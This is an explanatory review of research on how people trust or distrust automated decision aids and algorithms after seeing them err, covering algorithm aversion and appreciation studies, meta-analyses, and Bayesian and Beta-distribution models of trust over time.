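Most of the students in the 1999 experiments kept to their own answers even after learning that the aid had made far fewer errors. This suggests that a lopsided view of the aid's record doesn't fully explain the distrust, because seeing the whole record should correct that view.

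One reason may be that students received those totals only after about 200 slides, when many may have already made up their minds. A running count might have more effect because, from the start, it would include the hard slides, which students cannot mark unaided.

The errors that students had seen may also have influenced them more than the totals did. A student may remember particular soldiers that the aid overlooked and think, correctly, that they would have got those slides right. They may give less weight to the slides that only the aid got right, because an error count doesn't identify those slides. All-or-none thinking would have a similar effect, since no average would reassure a person who thinks that way.

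Totals also leave out useful information. With only the totals, the student in the example would do best to follow the aid on every slide and get 180 right. The student could get 190 right with a breakdown by difficulty.

Explaining an aid's errors may also reduce distrust. In the 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

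An explanation probably works by making an error look like the result of a particular weakness. A student who knows that the aid looks for contrasts can see how it might mistake a shadow for a person or miss a soldier whose uniform matches the ground. The student then has less reason to conclude that the aid is bad at everything.

However, the same explanation applies to good and bad aids alike. A routine that confuses shadows with soldiers once in 50 slides has the same weakness as one that does so once in five. In Lee and See's terms, such an explanation describes the aid's process, not its performance. To decide when to follow the aid, students also need to know how often it errs and whether they err more or less often themselves.

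Other ways of restoring trust also raise the question of whether the trust is deserved. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that the field still needed valid and reliable self-report measures of trust, so the size of the changes in trust in their 2003 studies is uncertain. The evidence that explanations affected behaviour is firmer, because reliance rose along with trust.

### Easy errors and difficult trials

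If people generalise from obvious errors, an aid that fails on easy cases should also lose influence on difficult ones, even if it performs well there. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this in two experiments. Participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid, and the researchers controlled which trials the aid got wrong.

In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. Participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials than the other group did, even though their aid missed none of the difficult targets and the other group's aid missed some.

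The second experiment also varied the type of error. Some participants had an aid that erred only on difficult trials, and others had one that also erred on easy trials. The errors were either misses or false alarms. Errors on easy trials again led people to distrust the aid and to disagree with it more on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, so people do not seem to have been reacting only to the danger of missing a target.

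The first experiment is the cleaner test of generalisation because the aid missed targets only on easy trials, so any doubt about it on difficult trials could not have come from misses on those trials. In the second experiment, the aid failed on both easy and difficult trials, so users might have doubted it on difficult trials because of its failures there. However, few real detectors would miss only the obvious targets, so the second experiment is closer to what people meet in practice.

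Distrust also worsened people's overall performance by changing how readily they reported targets. Participants who had seen easy errors lowered their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they required before reporting a target. As with an aid's alarm threshold, a lower criterion means more real targets found but also more false alarms.

This fits the third step of the sequence above, in which a user takes an obvious error as a sign of general incompetence. Madhavan and colleagues suggested giving operators specific information about what the automation cannot do, so that they could better compare its accuracy with their own. This would be more useful than a general reason why errors occur, such as that shadows can confuse the aid, because users would know when to follow it. For example, a student could learn that the aid overlooks soldiers in the open but finds nearly all of those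 hidden in bushes.

### When an easy error is good evidence

When people judge each other, they are often right to infer general incompetence from a mistake on an easy task. A pupil who can't add two fractions, for example, will probably struggle with algebra. This inference works because people tend to find the same things hard and usually learn the easier ones first.

The same reasoning can apply to a machine. Suppose a student is 90 per cent sure that their aid is a good one rather than a poor one. A good aid errs on 2 per cent of easy slides and 10 per cent of hard ones, while a poor aid errs on 20 per cent of easy slides and 50 per cent of hard ones. Bayes' rule revises a belief according to how well each possibility predicts what happened. After a single error, it gives the following results.

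| What the student learns | Probability that the aid is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% |
| The aid erred on a hard slide | 64% |
| The aid erred on an easy slide | 47% |

An easy error justifies a larger fall in trust than a hard one because a good aid rarely makes easy errors. This assumes that the slides people find easy are also easy for a good aid. If a good aid erred on 10 per cent of all slides and a poor one on 50 per cent, however difficult people found them, an easy error would reduce the probability that the aid is good to 64 per cent, exactly as a hard error does.

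An aid that works differently from a person may well fail on different pictures. A person can recognise a human outline even when the uniform nearly matches the ground in colour, but a routine that looks for contrast has little to go on. In another picture, the same routine might pick up a small bright patch that a person would miss in three-quarters of a second. Its failure on the first picture is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on the second.

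A justified loss of trust does not always change what the user should do. Given the figures in the table, a student who has seen one easy error should think it slightly more likely than not that the aid is poor. They should still expect it to be right on about 69 per cent of hard slides, because a good aid would get 90 per cent of them right and a poor one 50 per cent. A student who gets 60 per cent of hard slides right alone should therefore still follow the aid on them. A second easy error straight afterwards would lower the probability that the aid is good to about 8 per cent and its expected accuracy on hard slides to 53 per cent, so the student would do better alone. If the aid instead got the next 20 easy slides right, the probability that it is good would rise to about 98 per cent.

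An error on an easy item sometimes reveals a fault that affects everything the aid does. If a bag scanner fails to mark a large knife lying alone in a tray, the cause could be an odd gap in its training, which may leave its other results as good as ever, or a sensor that stopped working that morning, which may make them worthless. A guard can't tell which it is from one tray, and would be right to be suspicious until somebody has tested the machine with other items. Testing it on items that are hard for people would be especially informative, since the guard depends on it for those.

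Research on AI has found the same sensitivity to easy errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people rated a predictive model's accuracy lower when the tasks it failed were labelled "easy" than when they were labelled "difficult" or "impossible". The label matters because it affects what people expect of the model, whether or not the task is easy for it. Raux and Dreyfuss similarly found that people estimated accuracy to be lower after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task.

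Neither finding shows that people were wrong to react as they did. Whether they were wrong depends on how closely a task's difficulty for humans predicts the particular system's failures. The 2026 paper offers the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks might reduce people's use of an AI tool more than errors on hard ones because they are more surprising and leave users less certain about how the tool performs. This uncertainty can be reasonable. A user who assumed that a tool would handle simple requests, and then saw it fail at one, has learned that their assumptions are a poor guide to its other answers as well.

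How seriously to take an error also depends on what the user needs the tool for. Someone who needs help only with simple sums should take errors in simple sums very seriously, even if the tool does well at advanced mathematics. Someone who can do simple sums alone but needs help with advanced mathematics loses little from those errors, and should judge the tool by its accuracy on advanced problems, if anyone has measured it.

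## Are errors by machines judged more harshly than errors by people?

To show that people judge machines more harshly, researchers have to compare reactions to the same mistake by a machine and a person. A user who doubts a decision aid after an error on an easy task might doubt a colleague just as much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that made this comparison. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. An algorithm here is any formula or rule that turns evidence into a forecast. The paper gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would think little of their own mistake, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made the same one.

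### Betting on a model or a person

In Study 1, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. For each real past applicant, they saw eight facts, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a mixture of grades, peers' respect and career success. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same facts.

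Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and the true results. Another made its own 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or their own to count for all of ten more applicants, and was paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

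The other studies changed parts of this design. Study 2 compared three payment rules, and all 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts and their own. Studies 3a and 3b gave 410 and 1,036 online workers a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. These participants saw or made ten practice forecasts and then bet on a single forecast. Study 4 returned to the student task with 354 participants, who chose between the model and an earlier participant rather than between the model and themselves.

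The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both perform, and 610 of them saw the model make smaller errors on average. As a group, these 741 people were still among the least likely to choose the model.

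Participants' choices cost them a little money. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' own forecasts $1.38.

Participants also rated their confidence in each source on a five-point scale. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points. Seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human significantly only in Study 4, by about 0.2 points. That was also the only study in which the human was a stranger. In the others, participants were judging themselves, so some of their tolerance may have come from self-regard rather than a softer standard for people in general.

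### Harshness towards machines or leniency towards people

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in algorithms than in humans who make the same mistake. Participants' estimates of accuracy only partly support this. The table shows how accurate the control group expected the algorithm and the human to be, and how accurate people expected each to be after seeing its forecasts. The last column gives the actual success rate of each, in the paid stage for Studies 1 and 4 and overall for Study 3b.

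| Source and measure of success | Control group expected | Expected after seeing it perform | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: model within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Study 1: participant within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Study 4: model within 5 percentiles | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Study 4: other person within 5 percentiles | 45% | 37% | 14% |
| Study 3b: model exactly right | 61% | 30% | 12% |
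| Study 3b: participant exactly right | 33% | 17% | 4% |

Expectations of the model fell by more percentage points in each study, but they also started higher. In Study 3b, expectations of both sources fell by half. In Studies 1 and 4, expectations of the model also fell proportionally more.

People who had seen the model perform lost a good deal of confidence in it but still expected more successes than it could deliver. They overestimated human forecasters even more. In Study 3b, people who had seen the model's forecasts expected about two and a half times as many exact forecasts as it made, while those who had seen their own forecasts expected nearly four times as many as people made. People may therefore choose the less accurate human forecasts as much because they are lenient towards people as because they are harsh towards machines.

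Confidence does not fully explain the bets. People who had seen the model were, on average, about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most of them bet on the human. Most of those who rated the two equally also bet on the human. Participants rated their confidence only after betting, so some may have rated the model lower to justify their choice. This makes it hard to establish that falling confidence caused the choice.

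Participants in Studies 2 to 4 rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) accordingly proposed that an algorithm's errors would do less harm to trust if people saw them as opportunities for it to learn. Expecting a person to improve might be a good reason to forgive their errors, but it could not justify the bets in these experiments. Participants received no feedback during the paid forecasts in the student task, and they made only one paid forecast in the airline task. In Study 4, the other person had already finished.

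### How strong is the effect?

People bet less on the model after seeing it perform, even when it had outperformed the human. This is the least sensible of the results. The reduction among people who had seen the model win was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in Study 3a (p = .111, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if seeing the model had no effect). Dietvorst and colleagues also disclose that they had found weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a. They ran Study 3b, with more than twice as many participants, to make sure that the result of Study 3a was not due to chance. Study 3b found the effect again, including among those who had seen the model win (p = .002), but it came from the same team and used the same task.

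The reported test statistics can also be used to compare the size of the effect, so the table converts them into phi coefficients. Each coefficient compares people who saw both sources with people who never saw the model perform. A value of 0 means that seeing both sources made no difference to the bet, and a value of 1 means that it completely determined the bet.

| Study | Extra error in the human's practice forecasts | Phi, everyone who saw both | Phi, only those who saw the model win |
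|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students, self) | 15% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 4 (students, other person) | 15% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 3a (airlines, self) | 97% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3b (airlines, self) | 90% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

When the human's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, seeing both put far fewer people off the model. This suggests that people respond to the relative size of the errors they see. The comparison is rough, because the airline studies also used online workers, a different task and a single bet of up to $1. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a large enough advantage would win people over, since people would presumably bet on a model that got every case right. They found only that an advantage of this size was not enough.

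In Study 2, participants' choice between the model's forecasts and their own also depended on self-confidence. Those who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth were less likely to choose the model than those under stricter payment rules. They were about as confident in the model but more confident in themselves (3.2 against 2.7 on the five-point scale), probably because the target was easier to hit.

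### When people have seen no errors

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They then measured weight on advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and the first estimate. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

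In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, the average of earlier participants' guesses, which was only one pound off. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45 per cent, while those told that it came from people gave it 30 per cent. The gap was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (37 against 21 per cent) and for predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another (38 against 26 per cent).

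Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers in the field the materials from the attraction experiment and offered a prize for accurately predicting the result. They recruited most of the researchers through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement and decision-making. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight, but people gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more.

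The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion grew when people saw the model's results. In the Dietvorst studies, control groups who had seen no results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers still cited these 2015 studies as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

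The studies also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. In most of Logg's experiments, each participant received advice from a single outside source, labelled as an algorithm for some and as other people for the rest. In most of Dietvorst's, participants had to give up their own forecasts to use the algorithm. Logg and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving 403 people the airline task from Study 3a, again without showing any past performance. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent of those choosing between the algorithm and their own forecast. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the difference came from people having more confidence in themselves than in another participant. Still, reluctance to give up their own judgement was not enough to make most people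 reject the algorithm before they had seen it make errors.

The measures differed too, since people had to bet on either the algorithm or themselves but could revise an estimate by any amount. Someone who moves their estimate 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's advice might still bet on themselves, and so show appreciation when revising and aversion when betting.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's advice came from the estimates of 314. Logg and colleagues estimate that the best policy was to move halfway towards the single person's advice and all the way to the algorithm's. People moved 24 per cent of the way towards the person's advice and 34 per cent towards the algorithm's, so they underused the algorithm's advice by much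 more, even though they gave it more weight.

Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public the same four questions, including two on world politics. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as a person's, while the professionals resisted advice in general and heavily discounted it from either source. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from the algorithm. Doctors who ignore an alert may similarly be treating it like an unsolicited opinion from a colleague.

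### Expert, novice or AI

The human compared with the algorithm in these experiments was usually an ordinary participant. An algorithm that compares well with a stranger who has no special skill may compare badly with a specialist, who is the relevant alternative in most workplaces.

In the simulated X-ray experiment of *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues had participants judge medical images with support labelled as coming from artificial intelligence, a human expert or a human novice. For each participant, the support was perfect at first, then made errors, and then was perfect again. The perfect automation schema holds that people expect near-perfection from machines. If so, participants should have trusted the AI most at the start and lost the most trust in it when it made errors.

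In an experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people trusted an aid most when it was labelled an expert, less when it was labelled an AI and least when it was labelled a novice. Their estimates of its reliability followed the same order. Trust fell after failures under all three labels, and the researchers found no difference in how much people forgave them. They describe the result as evidence for an imperfect automation schema, in which people already expect a machine to have faults. The experiment cannot rule out a small difference, but it is direct evidence against the idea that people always judge machines more harshly for the same failure.

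Older findings are also consistent with an order in which the AI sits between the novice and the expert. Students in the soldier task expected far fewer errors from a machine than from a previous participant, and Logg's participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from ordinary people. People's expectations may also have changed since the early 2000s, when few had used a machine that gave advice.

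*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* suggests that people treat advice from an AI more cautiously than advice from a human, without necessarily thinking worse of it. In its two experiments, participants took longer to respond to advice from an AI. A model of their response times indicated that they needed more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. In the second experiment, they also agreed with it less often on difficult cases. If participants had simply expected the AI to be wrong, they should have needed less evidence to disagree with it, so needing more evidence in both directions looks like wariness.

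### The appeal of being exactly right

People might also reject a more accurate algorithm for a pattern of errors that they would reject in a person too. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that a small error in an otherwise perfect forecast matters more to them than the same amount of error added to a bad one.

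People can prefer the less accurate source if their displeasure grows more slowly than the size of the error. Suppose a model's forecasts are always 4 units off, while a person's are exactly right half of the time and 9 units off the other half. The person's average error is 4.5 units, so the model is more accurate on average. If displeasure equals the square root of the error, the model's forecasts cause 2 units of displeasure every time. The person's cause none half of the time and 3 units the other half, for an average of 1.5. Someone who reacts this way would choose the person's forecasts, even if they were labelled as the model's.

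The effect should be strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. There, even the best possible algorithm is seldom exactly right, and one that minimises average error tends to make cautious forecasts near the middle of the range. A person who guesses more boldly will sometimes be badly wrong and occasionally exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains the finding as a willingness to accept more very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones.

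Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, extends the argument to forecasts in general and proposes that people care more about being right than about how large their error is likely to be. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the forecast is for. A contestant who wins a prize only for an exact answer should choose the forecaster most likely to be exactly right, even if its average error is higher. A hospital deciding how many beds to staff should prefer the source with the lower average error, because large errors do more harm than small ones.

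The 2015 results fit this account poorly. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, participants thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. If they wanted only the best chance of a perfect forecast, they should have bet on the model. In Study 3b, among people who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 55 per cent of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

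A later explanation may partly account for why people judge machine errors more harshly. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants who had learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. Seeing a model err would then reduce trust in it by showing that it misses the target, while people don't hold human judgement to that target even though it misses by more.

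### What the averages show

Several meta-analyses have combined the results of experiments on human and machine advice. The most useful here, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and includes the experiments by Dietvorst's and Logg's teams. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a personalized answer. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task that meets both conditions.

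Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by a Cohen's d of 0.27, meaning the two averages differed by 0.27 standard deviations. Elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50. The table shows results for each of the four possible combinations, taken from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and excluding eight outliers. Positive figures favour AI. The last column is the range in which the results of about four in five comparable new studies should fall.

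| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personalisation | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four ranges include zero, so even a task that meets both conditions can produce aversion in a particular study. The capability and personalisation ratings also came from coders who assessed each context, and the original participants may have seen the tasks differently.

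Preference for AI was stronger when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. This is consistent with the soldier task, in which students said they favoured automated aids but often failed to use them. The preference was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, in studies where each person judged only one source, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

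People's stated preferences can also differ from how they treat a particular piece of advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants preferred human advice on average across ten topics and leaned towards AI only for technology and software. They preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, yet Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm when predicting romantic attraction. The framework would predict this difference, because asking for guidance about one's own love life is more personal than guessing what a stranger will like.

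On their own, these averages cannot show whether people judge errors by machines more harshly. The 2025 meta-analysis did not test whether its results depended on participants having seen either source make an error, so it combines people's first impressions of AI with their reactions to its failures. An average preference for humans might come from intolerance of AI's errors, a low opinion of AI at the start, or both.

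Other recent reviews ask even broader questions. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21), which it describes as strongly dependent on context and often a product of how researchers study it. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 943 effect sizes on robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing, and found that customers may be sceptical of them but value their performance. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, used 1,191 effect sizes from customer service to examine whether functional, psychological and social risks change how people perceive automated agents. Customers may dislike a chatbot because it seems cold, even if they have never seen it make a mistake.

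## How does trust fall and recover over time, and is the fall a mistake?

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an influential early experiment that tracked people's trust as a system worked, failed and worked again. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to the automation. The automation controlled the equipment directly and gave no advice, so it was not a decision aid, but later studies of decision aids adopted the same approach.

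As Yang and colleagues describe the experiment, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell a lot after each fault.

Lee and Moray used these ratings to build a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the value before it. Its three terms were the person's trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a pump fault had occurred. Because of the first term, a single fault can depress trust well after the pump is working again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault lowers someone's trust from 8 to 5, and that 70 per cent of any shortfall carries over to the next trial. Trust would be 2.1 points below its old level after one good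 trial, 1.5 after two and still 0.5 after five.

### Gradual gains and sudden losses

Failures also had more effect than successes in an experiment with a decision aid. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Whenever part of the system broke down, the aid offered a diagnosis, which students could check against the raw readings before accepting it. They knew the aid was highly reliable but not perfect.

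Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the same experiment at greater length and explain the idea behind it. They propose that two feedback loops control trust. In the positive loop, each correct diagnosis raises trust a little, and the user gradually puts less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong, the user learns that checking is unnecessary and checks even less. A failure sets off the negative loop, which lowers trust and makes the user check more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

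To compare the loops, the researchers followed two groups of students through four half-hour blocks, in which the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses. One group saw the aid fail only at the very end, while the other also saw it fail at the very start. Students rated how trustworthy the aid was on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end of the session.

In the group with no early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. The failure at the end then cut it to slightly below where it had started. In the group with the early failure, trust fell sharply at once, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up fully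 for one early failure.

Trust came back in this group, but the students who had seen the early failure still checked more than the others. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent in the other group, and the gap lasted throughout the session. The extra checking seems to have helped. Across all four groups in the experiment, including two that worked for only one block, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

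### The effect of a single answer

Failures in these two experiments were rare, which might be the only reason they had such a large effect. Yang and colleagues tested aids that were wrong much more often, in 10, 20 or 30 per cent of 40 trials. On each trial of their picture-recognition task, participants chose one of two pictures, saw which one the aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. Because there were only two pictures, they could work out whether the aid had been right.

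The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next, on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out cases where people rejected advice that agreed with their own first answer, because this rarely happened.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
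| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Comparing rows in which the person's own answers were the same isolates the effect of the advice. When both answers were wrong, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. When both answers were right, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2, or 3.1 to 1. Errors moved trust about three times as far as correct answers, even for aids that erred often. But people varied a great deal. The standard deviations of the three falls were between 4.2 and 4.6 points, about as large as the falls.

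The rows also differ in ways that the aid's accuracy cannot explain. Participants who started with the right answer and received wrong advice lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up wrong, but only 3.7 if they ended up right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when chance or other people also affected that result. In their example, a decision system wrongly rates two patients as having a very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time. The other cannot afford an examination and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, so the two cases are equally good evidence about its accuracy.

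The experiment is weaker evidence of outcome bias than this example suggests, because participants helped determine the outcome. They ended up wrong when they abandoned a correct answer to follow the aid, and right when they ignored it. People probably followed the aid on trials when they trusted it more, so their trust had further to fall. They may also have resented being talked out of a correct answer. A cleaner test would keep people's choices the same and randomly vary whether a wrong recommendation did any harm.

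When the aid was right, the outcome made no significant difference (1.6 points against 1.9). Yang and colleagues suggest that a self-serving bias may have hidden the effect, with people who reached the correct final answer because of the aid giving it too little credit. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which people judge one thing differently because they have just seen something else. Here, participants could compare the advice with their own first answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong answer and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the person had been right at first (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference could easily be chance (p = .07).

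A contrast effect need not be a mistake. If trust means expecting the aid to help, advice that corrects a user's error can reasonably raise trust more than advice that repeats what the user already knows, because it is more useful. When the aid gets a picture wrong that the user recognised unaided, the picture is also more likely to be an easy one, and errors on easy pictures can be a sign of a poor aid. Yang and colleagues treat both the contrast effect and outcome bias as departures from rational judgement, but outcome bias is harder to defend.

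### How trust comes back

Trust can recover much faster than it did on the simulated spacecraft. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that steered and kept its speed while they watched videos. The drivers remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes, and the car failed only in the third, when it twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For 20 of the drivers, the swerves came near the beginning of that drive, which left time to observe how trust recovered.

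Eight times per drive, the researchers asked the 20 drivers over the simulator's intercom to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Trust fell significantly after the first failure. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the next few ratings until it had fully recovered. The drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, but this increase soon disappeared. With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a small lasting loss of trust.

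Ebinger and colleagues explain the pattern through mental models, meaning people's understanding of what a system does and why. An unexpected swerve immediately contradicts the driver's mental model and removes the basis for trust. Regaining trust takes longer because the driver has to see the car working properly and then revise the model to allow for the failure. The experiment did not measure mental models, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

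Trust may also have recovered quickly because drivers get evidence continuously. Once the swerving stops, they can see the car handle every bend and every passing car. The students on the spacecraft saw only five diagnoses in half an hour. They also could not tell a good diagnosis from a bad one without opening the readings, which may be why their checking lasted longer than the drivers' monitoring. The amount of new evidence people get from ten minutes without an error can therefore vary greatly between systems.

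Trust also becomes steadier as people gain experience. In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory with help from four aids in turn, each for 30 trials. The first aid was always right. The other three, which came in random order, were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time on average. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every glass, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

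Early on, people trusted the three imperfect aids about equally, at roughly 0.6. Each failure lowered trust by less as the trials went on, which Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust. Successes had their largest effect between about the 10th and 18th trials, and little effect towards the end. Within 30 trials, average trust had settled in the same order as the aids' accuracy, so people had learned to tell a good aid from a mediocre one even though failures changed their trust more than successes did.

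### A model that counts successes and failures

A linear time-series model like Lee and Moray's cannot reproduce this growing steadiness, because a fault lowers trust by the same amount whether it comes on the second trial or the two-hundredth. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) proposed a model in which each event affects trust less as experience builds up. It uses the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1.

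The model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experience and β for bad. Predicted trust is the good experience as a share of the whole:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, *w*ₛ, to α, and each failure adds another, *w*_f, to β. The starting totals represent the person's expectations before use. Someone who starts with α = 80 and β = 20 has a predicted trust of 0.80. If *w*ₛ is 20 and *w*_f is 50, a success raises this to 100/120, or 0.83, and a failure lowers it to 80/150, or 0.53. After many cases the totals are large, so one more success or failure changes predicted trust very little.

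If the aid's reliability stays at *r*, trust eventually settles at:

*r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

With equal weights, this is *r*, so trust ends up equal to reliability. With a larger weight for failures, trust ends up below reliability. The table uses weights of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang chose as an illustration rather than estimated from data.

| Reliability of the aid | Trust settles at, equal weights | Trust settles at, weights of 20 and 50 |
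|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while a detector warned them of threats in the drones' pictures. The detector was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of cases, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model used that person's first ten ratings and the other 38 people's data, then received one new rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. Guo and Yang had to remove information about what users did from both rival models, so the comparison shows how well each model predicts trust from the aid's record alone.

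Most people's trust changed a good deal at first and then settled, as the model assumes. Guo and Yang call these people Bayesian decision makers. They also found "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust was constantly low. Four of the 39 people gave very low ratings almost throughout. An average curve would hide such people, although a designer might have most reason to worry about them.

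In *TIP* (2023), other researchers extend the same idea to teams of several people and robots, where a teammate's report about a robot can also change a person's trust in it.

For most people, the fitted weight for failures was larger than the weight for successes. This could mean that they overreact to failures, but it could also result from how they use the rating scale. Suppose someone correctly believes that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, but marks their trust at 62 because they think an aid that errs once in five cases deserves no more. The model can match that rating only by giving failures two and a half times the weight of successes, and the extra weight comes entirely from how the person uses the scale.

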